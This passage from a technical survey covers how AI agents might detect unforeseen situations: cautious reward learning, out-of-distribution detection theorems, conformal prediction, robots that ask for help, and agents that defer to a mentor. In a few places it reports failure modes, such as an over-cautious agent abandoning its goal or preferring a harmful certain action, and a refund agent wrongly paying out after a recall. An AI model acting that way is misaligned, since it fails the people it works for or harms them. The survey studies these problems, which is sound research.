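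On 12×12 grid maps, the earlier single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully recovered the true reward. The batch method recovered it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. In Liampas's version where each batch contained features absent from all earlier ones, the agent needed about 40 answers. While the agent was still unsure of the true reward, the risk-averse planner roughly halved the variance of the rewards its behavior could earn.

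These numbers are encouraging for a robot that meets new terrain, but a program with access to the true reward supplied the answers. The agent's list of features already included the "unknown" ones, with their values held at zero, much like the lava indicator in the easier half of Lavaland. The agent had to learn how much a new feature raised or lowered the reward, but it did not have to notice that a feature was missing from its list. Liampas also reports a side effect called blindness to success, in which the agent values certainty so highly that it stays in safe cells and gives up on the goal. In an extreme case, he notes, it could prefer a harmful action with a certain reward to the intended action with an uncertain one.

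### Caution learned from training data

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the designer's imagined setting and uses only training data. Its agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly. It can instead choose an eleventh action, which earns 0.25 points whatever the image. The researchers think of this action as asking for help, but the agent has no such label for it. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions match for the eleventh action, whose reward never varies, but may differ for an image unlike any in training. The planner repeatedly draws several of these networks and improves its choices under the least favourable of them.

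The researchers then showed the agent pictures of clothing. A policy based on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. When the most cautious planner planned for each image alone, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and only 2% of ordinary digits. When it planned for all the clothing images together, it asked for help on only 29% of them, because no single network was pessimistic about every image.

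Unlike Lavaland, this test gives both error rates, and they are low for clothing. Handwritten letters were harder. The planner asked for help on 68% of them and missed those that look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. An *o* is as wrong an input for a digit reader as a boot, but the networks agree in classifying it as a zero. The kettle messages would go undetected for the same reason.

Caution also depended on the amount of training data. When trained on 1% of the digit images, the networks had not learned that the eleventh action gives a reliable reward, and the cautious planner was no more likely to choose it than the others.

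In a small driving simulation, the agent trained on roads with obstacles only in the ditches, then encountered obstacles on the road. Ordinary policies drove at nearly full speed, while cautious ones slowed and hit fewer obstacles. The networks can learn from thousands of images, but the planner still needs a table of every state and an exact evaluation of each policy in every round. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this requirement a critical limitation.

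### Requirements for agents outside their design scope

Wray and colleagues don't offer an inference of this kind. They list eight requirements for an agent that leaves its design scope. It should:

- survive in places where one failure can be final;
- cope with changes that it cannot undo;
- handle long tasks with several goals;
- make up for what its sensors miss;
- learn new strategies and adapt old ones;
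- react as fast as the situation demands;
- carry on with its mission at the first encounter;
- improve after only a few.

They find that no existing approach meets all eight. A drone that flies home whenever something is odd abandons its mission and learns nothing. A program that ignores a novelty at first and adapts gradually may suffer a catastrophe before it adapts. An agent that heads back to familiar states has to assume it can still reach them, and the same objection applies to the Lavaland robot's preference for its training behavior.

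Wray and colleagues' own proposal borrows from appraisal theory, a psychological account of emotion in which people quickly judge how new, urgent or pleasant a situation is, whether it helps their goals and how much control they have. An agent would make similar judgments about any situation and use them to choose a decision strategy. It would act at once if something is new, urgent and threatening, and investigate if something is new but can wait. Wray and colleagues have not built this, and they leave open how to compute each judgment and whether a mapping from judgments to strategies would carry over from one field to another. They require the agent to detect an event in time to respond but set no limit on false alarms.

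It is also unclear which judgment would stand out on the morning of the recall. No single complaint is urgent, and each refund pleases a customer, which is one of the owner's goals. An agent would judge the refunds bad for the shop only if it already understood who ought to pay, and then it would not need the appraisal to notice the problem.

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) describes a five-step process for cases in which an agent cannot satisfy all its orders, rules and norms at once. The agent recognizes that the conflict is new, works out what kind of conflict it is, looks for information that may be relevant, proposes and selects a course of action, and carries it out while checking whether the conflict is over.

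They illustrate the process with simulations of an uncrewed naval ship. In one, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once and the ship can reach only one. Its duty to intervene applies equally to all four, so ranking its duties doesn't help. It does best by combining each vessel's likely ransom with the chance of arriving in time. Then a command memo reports that merchant vessels of every size now carry water cannons. A ship that doesn't revise its expectations keeps protecting vessels that could have defended themselves and leaves others exposed.

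The memo is the closest thing in these simulations to a recall notice, because it makes an old assumption false without changing any rule. But the simulations compare a ship that uses the memo with one that ignores it, so they don't test whether a ship would recognize on its own that the memo matters. Jones and colleagues list the knowledge required for every step except recognition, which they liken to out-of-distribution detection. In the pirate case, the ship has four duties and can fulfil only one, which at least signals that something is wrong. The kettle refunds give no such signal, because they conflict with no other rule or duty.

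## Proofs about what a trained model can detect

Jones and colleagues liken recognizing an unforeseen situation to out-of-distribution detection, about which computer scientists have proved several theorems. Some concern how confident one common type of network is on inputs far from its training data. Others apply to any detector that learns only from known data.

### Why confidence grows with distance

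The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs is a classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a score for each category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A threshold on the highest probability could catch unfamiliar inputs if that probability fell whenever an input was unlike the training data, but *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a common type of network it rises as inputs move far from the training data.

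These networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. Together the units divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every score is a fixed weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant.

Now multiply an input x by a growing scale t, as if turning up the brightness of a picture without limit. The points tx lie along a straight line from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it never comes back. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the gap between the scores of two classes is

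t · (V₁ − V₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the weights of the two classes in that region and a₁ and a₂ are their constants. The gap changes in proportion to t. Suppose that there are two classes, the gap is 0.5 per unit of scale, and the constants cancel. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)), which comes to 62% at scale 1, 99.3% at scale 10 and 99.995% at scale 20. The input has not become more typical of its class. The network has merely extended a straight line far past its last training example.

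By the theorem, almost any input x can be scaled so that the network's confidence is as close to 100% as one likes. This requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

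Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't help. A common correction for overconfidence divides every score by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax step. In the example, a temperature of 10 would only move the point of 99.995% confidence from scale 20 to scale 200. Letting the classifier decline when its confidence is low fails too, because its confidence is high far from the data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that the problem also affects methods that combine several networks and measure how much they disagree. Far from the data, these methods' uncertainty measures settle at fixed values instead of continuing to rise.

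Radial basis function networks behave differently because they score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Each example's influence fades with distance, so an input far from all of them gets nearly the same probability for every class. Hein and colleagues called achieving something similar for neural networks a very important open problem.

### Two repairs and their guarantees

Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to be unsure about noise. They made half of their noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images and the other half at random, and penalized the network for any confidence about them. A stronger version searches for the change of up to 0.3 per pixel that most raises the network's confidence about each noise image, then trains the network on the changed image. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated real images, but it guarantees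 nothing far from the training data, because the trained network still uses ReLUs and the theorem still applies to it.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a similar method on a small artificial dataset. Its confidence drops just outside the data and climbs again farther out. Their own repair adds a class for unknown inputs, with the score

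w · G(x)² + b

where G(x) holds the features that the network computes just before its output, each of them squared, and all the weights in w are positive. The ordinary scores grow in proportion to the features, while this one grows with their squares and so eventually overtakes them.

Rashid and colleagues prove two things about the added class. With it, no network's confidence in an ordinary class can approach 100% as the scale grows. If the network is built from ReLUs, the added class also ends up with the highest probability for almost any input, under the same condition on identical weights. Both guarantees apply only in the limit of large scale. In the example above, if the network has a single feature equal to t and w is 0.01, the added class overtakes the ordinary one only at scale 50, and at scale 20 the network is still 99.7% confident in the wrong answer. Rashid and colleagues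 therefore also train the added class on unrelated data, which helps it catch closer inputs but comes with no proof.

### Transformers and language models

The ReLU theorem does not apply to today's language models, most of which are transformers. Text consists of units from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can move a message twenty times farther out in the same direction. Transformers also normalize the numbers inside their layers to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues point out that this layer normalization bounds a network's scores, so its confidence cannot approach 100% as the input moves farther out.

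Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that when an infinitely wide network without layer normalization is fully trained, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Adding a single normalized layer keeps the average output over random starting weights bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The bound also holds for a wide family of architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by normalization.

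Bounded scores can still give high confidence, up to 99.995% if the gap between two scores is capped at 10. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues prove also gets looser as the training set grows, and it depends on how training proceeds. They show that no single bound covers every set of weights that fits the training data equally well. Normalization therefore removes one cause of overconfidence on strange inputs but does not make the model's confidence on them low.

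The closest impossibility proof for language models is about detecting false statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that sees true statements one after another and can check, for any statement, whether the language model would produce it. The detector must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces a false statement. They prove that it can do so only if it could also work out, from the same examples, exactly which statements are true, which is impossible for most collections of possible truths.

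Suppose, for example, that a language model produces every whole number, and the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. A detector that keeps seeing only the numbers 1 to 100 must eventually conclude that the limit is 100 and that the model errs. If 101 then appears, it must withdraw that conclusion. If there is no limit, an unlucky order of examples can make it keep changing its verdict forever. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives statements labelled as false. Their setup leaves out prompts and allows unlimited time. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a similar handicap, since they usually learn only from examples of known data.

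### What it means for detection to be learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector can overcome this handicap. The detector trains on known data and then meets a mixture in which a share α of the inputs is unknown. Its risk is

R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in is its error on known inputs and R_out its error on unknown ones. Leaving aside known inputs that it sorts into the wrong category, these are its rates of false alarms and misses. Detection is learnable if some training procedure brings the risk as close as desired to that of the best available detector as the sample grows. The same sample size must also suffice for every pairing of known and unknown data under consideration.

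Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition. For every α, the lowest possible R must equal (1 − α) times the lowest possible R_in plus α times the lowest possible R_out. So avoiding false alarms must not make it harder to avoid misses. The condition is necessary because the training data contain no unknown inputs and no information about α, so the same detector has to do well whether unknown inputs are rare or common.

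Overlap between known and unknown data breaks the condition. Suppose a warehouse's known parcels weigh 0 to 2 kg and its unknown ones weigh 1 to 3 kg, with all weights in each range equally likely. Accepting every parcel causes no false alarms, and flagging every parcel causes no misses, so the lowest possible error of each kind is zero. But if half the parcels are unknown, any detector that goes by weight is wrong about at least a quarter of them, because half of each kind weigh between 1 and 2 kg. Whether the detector should accept or flag the parcels in that range also depends on α, since accepting them is better if unknown parcels are rare and flagging them is better if they are common. Fang and colleagues prove that if every pairing of known and unknown data is possible, detection is not learnable for any set of detectors that contains at least two that differ in what they flag.

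Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the detector is told α. It can then sometimes match the best available detector even if the in-distribution and OOD data overlap, but that detector still makes mistakes.

### Why separate data are not always enough

Detection can be hard even when no input could be both known and unknown. Suppose a shop issues gift codes at random from an enormous range and forgers invent others, so no code is both genuine and forged. An agent that has seen 1,000 genuine codes still can't judge a new one, which may be forged or may be a genuine code it hasn't seen.

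Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure the flexibility of a set of detectors by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set can divide into known and unknown in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning in ordinary classification, but it is not enough here if at least one detector flags each input and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. When known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

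Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, prove the same for classifiers built from transformers. Text of limited length does satisfy their condition, because a vocabulary of 50,000 units allows only about 10^470 messages of 100 units. But a detector that flagged every message it had not seen word for word would also satisfy the definition of learning, because with enough examples, more than any shop will ever collect, it would have seen nearly every message customers send.

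Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition so that the sample size may depend on the data. The gift-code detector could then keep collecting genuine codes until new ones had almost stopped appearing. A detector for continuous measurements such as weights cannot do this, because exact values need not repeat. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that separation alone is not enough even under the relaxed definition. Any finite sample fits infinitely many arrangements of known and unknown data, and a detector that allows for all of them has to flag too much. The proof disproves a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work.

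They also show that no training procedure can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all such arrangements. If 10% of inputs are unknown, this bound is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has a risk of 10%.

Their positive results add assumptions about the shape of the data. If unknown inputs always lie farther than a given distance from known ones, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example. This detector never misses an unknown input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the known region. If that region might be arbitrarily large, no sample size fixed in advance is guaranteed to fill it. The table gives their results for continuous inputs.

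| What the detector may assume | Sample size fixed in advance | Sample as large as the case requires |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown data don't overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| They lie more than a given distance apart | Learnable if the known region has a given maximum size | Learnable |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them cannot change abruptly | Learnable if the known region has a given maximum size | Learnable |
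| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the known data have a density | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Learnable |

The last two rows differ because a convex region can hold most of its data on its edge. Suppose 90% of the known inputs lie on the rim of a disc. A detector that accepts everything between its training examples will cover the inside of the disc but touch the rim only at those examples, so it will flag nearly all of that 90%. If the data have a density, none of them lie on the rim.

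Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties of this kind.

### Assumptions about the unknown

Other proofs reach a similar conclusion. Many detectors reduce an input to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that for nearly any such score, other input distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the known data. A detector that flags 5% of known inputs will also flag 5% of inputs from those distributions. According to *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), flagging the least probable inputs is optimal if unknown data are spread evenly over the space in which the detector measures probability, which is a strong assumption about data nobody has seen.

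Even a sample of the new inputs does not remove the need for assumptions about how the data has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new inputs without their correct labels works for every possible change in the data.

A model may also discard the feature that would reveal a strange input. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove this for training data that all come from one domain, such as X-rays. A model that sorts X-rays by disease gains nothing from recording that each image is an X-ray, since they all are. If training keeps only the information needed to predict the labels, the model retains nothing about the domain and may confidently diagnose a photograph. Real training rarely discards that much, but they argue that detection is unreliable even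 if a little of the domain information survives. They recommend first checking the domain with a general-purpose network not adapted to the task.

The shop could have the same problem. If its owner adapted a model using old complaints in which the shop always paid, nothing in that training would require the model to track who ought to pay, which is the feature that matters in the kettle case.

Even with the feature preserved, the theorems would not apply to the owner's problem, because they concern unfamiliar inputs and the kettle messages are familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) comes closer by defining out-of-distribution inputs relative to an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. But the owner never stated that complaints are unrelated, so that condition is not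 part of the domain.

If "known" instead stands for the cases the owner had in mind, the argument about overlap still applies. A buyer could write "my kettle is faulty, please refund my $60" the day before the recall, when the case is routine, or the day after, when it is not. No detector that reads only the message can distinguish the two cases. One that also sees the recall notice or the length of the queue might, but training it as these theorems assume would require a sample of the cases she had in mind, which her order history does not provide.

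## Guarantees from declining to answer or asking for help

A system that cannot detect every unfamiliar input can still limit its errors by answering only when it is likely to be right and passing everything else to a person. Researchers have proved guarantees for such systems, some of which hold for any model, however inaccurate. But each guarantee depends on an assumption about future cases that unforeseen cases tend to violate.

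### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose an agent sorts 100 customer messages with 99% confidence on 60 of them, 90% on 30 and 60% on 10, and it is right as often as these figures imply. A wrong answer costs the shop $20, and asking the owner takes $1 worth of her time.

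| Agent answers | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 7.6 | 7.6% | $152 |
| At 90% confidence or more | 90% | 3.6 | 4% | $82 |
| At 99% confidence | 60% | 0.6 | 1% | $52 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | – | $100 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a trade-off curve. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow showed that the best point on it comes from declining whenever the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from declining. Here an error is 20 times as bad as a question, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

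Chow's rule is optimal if the confidence figures are true probabilities of being right. In the kettle case, an agent could be 99% sure, and correct, that a refund falls under the owner's rule. The request would land in the top group, and the agent would pay.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that copies an expert's actions and then works in a changed environment, where a selector checks each step and halts the agent if it rejects one. If the task has H steps and a wrong action loses at most C, the agent's expected loss compared with the expert is at most 2CHγ, where γ is the tolerated error per step. For a task of 50 steps with a maximum loss of $100 per wrong action, limiting the expected loss to at most $1 requires a γ of 0.0001, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/γ². The method also requires a sample of the situations that the expert would meet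 in the changed environment, though not the right actions for them, so the shop owner would have to supply messages from the recall before it happened.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need accurate confidence figures. It turns any score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The "split" version sets aside some data for calibration, which the model doesn't see in training. Suppose the owner accepts a 10% error rate:

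1. She takes 99 old messages and marks the right action for each: refund, replace, send repair instructions or refer the buyer elsewhere.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action. The message's nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.7.
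4. For a new message, the prediction set contains every action with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%.

The set contains the right action with a probability of at least 90% if the new message's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 others. The score then has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold. For n calibration cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. A poor model raises the threshold and makes the sets larger, but the 90% guarantee still holds.

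In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of cases whose right answer is in the set, not the share that the system answers.

### How an unforeseen case breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the 100 cases would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but cases from before and after a recall do not. Suppose the calibration messages include several about faulty kettles, all rightly refunded. On the morning of the recall, the model assigns a kettle refund a probability of 97%, so the prediction set contains only the refund. The right action is now to refer the buyer to the manufacturer, which the set omits in all 800 cases. An agent that asks for help only when the set contains more than one action never asks, because each set contains only one.

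Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all messages. Suppose 1% of messages concern recalls, both in calibration and in use, and the sets miss the right action for all of them. If the sets contain it for 91% of the other messages, overall coverage is 0.99 × 91%, or 90.1%, which meets the guarantee. The calibration data would include about one recall message, and its score would probably be among the nine highest, where changing it from 0.75 to 0.99 would not affect the threshold.

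*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) raises the same concern about subgroups of patients, who may all get inaccurate predictions while the average looks fine. The owner could calibrate separately for each kind of message she can name, but that leaves out the kinds she didn't foresee. A 90% guarantee for each individual message would solve this, but no useful one is possible without assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions, a method with that guarantee would have to give intervals of infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result for inputs that vary continuously, where any such method must produce trivial prediction sets. In the shop, an agent with this guarantee would have sets that usually contain every action, so it would ask about most messages.

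### Weighting and sequential tests

Conformal prediction can be corrected for one kind of change, called covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common but the right answer to each stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often its input occurs in use as in calibration. If messages sent at night become twice as common, each night-time score counts double.

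*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the ratio is known, and that it covers only inputs that could also have occurred in calibration. Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and 0.99 for the rest, because the group has grown from about 0.05% of inputs to 1%. A bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, so 400 examples would count as 19.

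Weighting the calibration cases doesn't help the refund agent. If its input is the message alone, the messages are the same as before but the right answer has changed, so this isn't a covariate shift. If the input includes the recall notice, there are no relevant cases to weight, because no calibration case contains one.

Another approach is to monitor the whole stream of cases for signs that they are no longer exchangeable. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews the methods, which work like a series of bets. For each new case, the test computes a p-value, roughly the share of cases so far with a score at least as high. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the p-values will be uneven. By Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses, the chance that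 his capital ever reaches C dollars is at most 1/C if the cases are exchangeable. Reaching $100 is therefore evidence of change at the 1% level.

Suppose his bet multiplies his capital by 5.5 when the p-value is 0.1 or less and halves it otherwise. The bet is fair because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Three odd cases in a row take him to $166, but one odd case takes him only to $5.50, and three ordinary cases after it reduce that to 69 cents. To reach $100 on a single case, he would have to stake everything on that case being among the oddest 1%. He also loses most of his capital during long periods with few odd cases. Vovk covers a variant, CUSUM, that measures growth from the lowest point so far. Its guarantee limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

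Such a test could catch the recall if its score counted recent messages about the same product. The alarm might come after a handful of kettles instead of 800, which would save most of the $48,000, but it might also go off every December. The test would not help a human agent like Adam, whose contract for gaming books contained one strange clause.

### Robots that ask which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A typical instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The method, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for "an option not listed here", and takes the model's probability for each. The options whose probability passes a threshold, calibrated on 400 labelled examples, form the prediction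 set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

The steps of a multi-step task depend on each other, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks and scores each by its worst step. This guarantees that, with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least the chosen share of new tasks.

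Ren and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 model on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences in 50 trials, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Toy food, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | – |
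| Kitchen, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | – |

The plans met their targets but required many questions. A simpler method that added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total needed help even more often to achieve the same planning success, on 72% of steps with the toy food and in 81% of kitchen trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two options regardless of their content, planning success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%.

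The guarantee does not cover the gap in the kitchen between 87% correct plans and 76% completed tasks, because it assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object and that the person helps faithfully. More important for unforeseen cases, the researchers defined the range of scenarios themselves and drew the calibration examples from it, and the metal bowl was one of the hazards they had thought of. The model can use "an option not listed here" to signal that nothing fits, but only if it assigns that option enough probability.

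Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and to distinguish reasons for asking. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, attribute much of the over-asking to training that ignores prediction sets. They add a training penalty for sets that contain a wrong action alongside the right one. They report lower help rates than other training methods on robot planning problems, and robustness in hardware tests where the tasks and surroundings differed from those in calibration. That robustness is an experimental finding and is not covered by the conformal guarantee, which assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

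*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system samples several movements from the robot's controller, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then chooses among them or answers "none of the above". The robot acts if the resulting set contains one movement, asks a question if it contains several options, and asks for a demonstration to learn the skill if it contains only "none of the above". Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over steering methods without calibration, which may pick a faulty movement when all of them are faulty.

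*DROM* (2026) uses conformal sets to separate requests that match one of a robot's skills from requests that don't. Of 750 test requests, 230 produced a set with exactly one skill and went to a small classifier. The other 520 went to a language model, which classified 389 correctly and got 131 wrong, or 17% of all requests. The benefit of flagging a request as uncertain therefore depends on how accurately the next system or person handles it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also lists a method that checks plans against explicit assumptions, which is closer to the shop owner's problem, although she never stated her assumptions.

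### Asking a mentor

Conformal planners need a calibration set before they start work. Other proofs cover agents that start with no knowledge and learn from a mentor while they work, in settings where one mistake can be irreversible. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't be safe in these settings, since any untried action might be disastrous.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an ideal agent that assigns a probability to every world-model in a large collection, which must include the true one. The agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts instead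 if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event. For any event E within a limit on computational complexity, the collection contains a model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the worst-case set, so the agent avoids E or lets the mentor decide.

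The probability that the agent causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to that model. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. Computing such an agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple collections of models. The results on performance and deferring hold only in the limit, with no rate of convergence.

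"Unfamiliar" here means that an event has never happened in the agent's own history. If the owner once refunds a recalled kettle, the theorem no longer protects against the agent doing the same. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent would hesitate over many of them.

Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, measure how unfamiliar a situation is by how uncertain the agent is about what its mentor would do. The agent deliberately underestimates the probability that the mentor would take each action, acts with those reduced probabilities, and asks the mentor for help the rest of the time. If its low estimates are 60% for a refund and 15% for a replacement, it asks 25% of the time. If an event would have been unlikely with the mentor in charge, its probability with the agent in charge is then bounded.

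*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest situation in which the agent has already asked. It scores the agent by its chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, and defines regret as the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees these chances, only the mentor's answers. The key assumption, local generalization, is that using the mentor's action for a situation x′ in another situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

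Without further assumptions, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret provably approaches 1, the maximum. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With 500 sections and L = 1, a wrong action lowers the chance of surviving a round by at most 0.1%. But an agent that guesses and gets half the sections wrong has only about an 8% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, while the mentor survives for certain.

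The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Broadly, the agent follows the policy that best fits the mentor's answers so far. Before acting, it looks at the past situations where it asked because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose the action it now plans to take. If the nearest of these is farther away than a threshold, it asks the mentor. Its total regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as T grows.

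The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T rounds grows as T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, that is about 250,000 questions if n is 2 and 720,000 if n is 10. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent might need far fewer questions.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions have lasting effects and the agent must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state, so an agent that ruins its prospects early gets no credit for making the best of what remains. As in the earlier result, average regret per step and the rate of asking for help go to zero.

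The agent doesn't have to know how to describe situations as numbers, but it needs a way to compute the distances between them, and Plaut and colleagues concede that this is hard. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone would violate local generalization, while a better one would place the two spots far apart.

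In the kettle case, the agent would ask only if its measure of distance reflected who ought to pay and not just the wording of the message. Even then, the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If it sends the owner a single message about a faulty kettle, without the recall notice or the rest of the queue, she may well approve the refund.

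## Laboratory tests of open-set and out-of-distribution detection

Researchers have tested open-set and out-of-distribution detection for more than a decade, first mostly on photographs and later also on agents in simulated worlds. Garov and Chaudhuri suspected that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because benchmark data have convenient properties.

Most classifiers are built on the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the categories in their training data. A classifier trained only on mugs, lamps and kettles will give one of those three labels to a photograph of a toaster. Because unfamiliar inputs do occur in an open world, open-set recognition requires a classifier to sort inputs from the categories it was trained on and reject all others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues,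 2021) describes the usual test, in which researchers train a model on some of a dataset's categories and test it on all of them. Tests of out-of-distribution detection usually take the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset.

### Open space and OpenMax

In 2013 the computer scientist Walter Scheirer and colleagues proposed a way to measure how far a classifier overreaches. They called the region far from all training examples open space, and defined the open space risk of a recognition function f as

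R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x as a member of the category and 0 if it doesn't. O is open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. The risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space.

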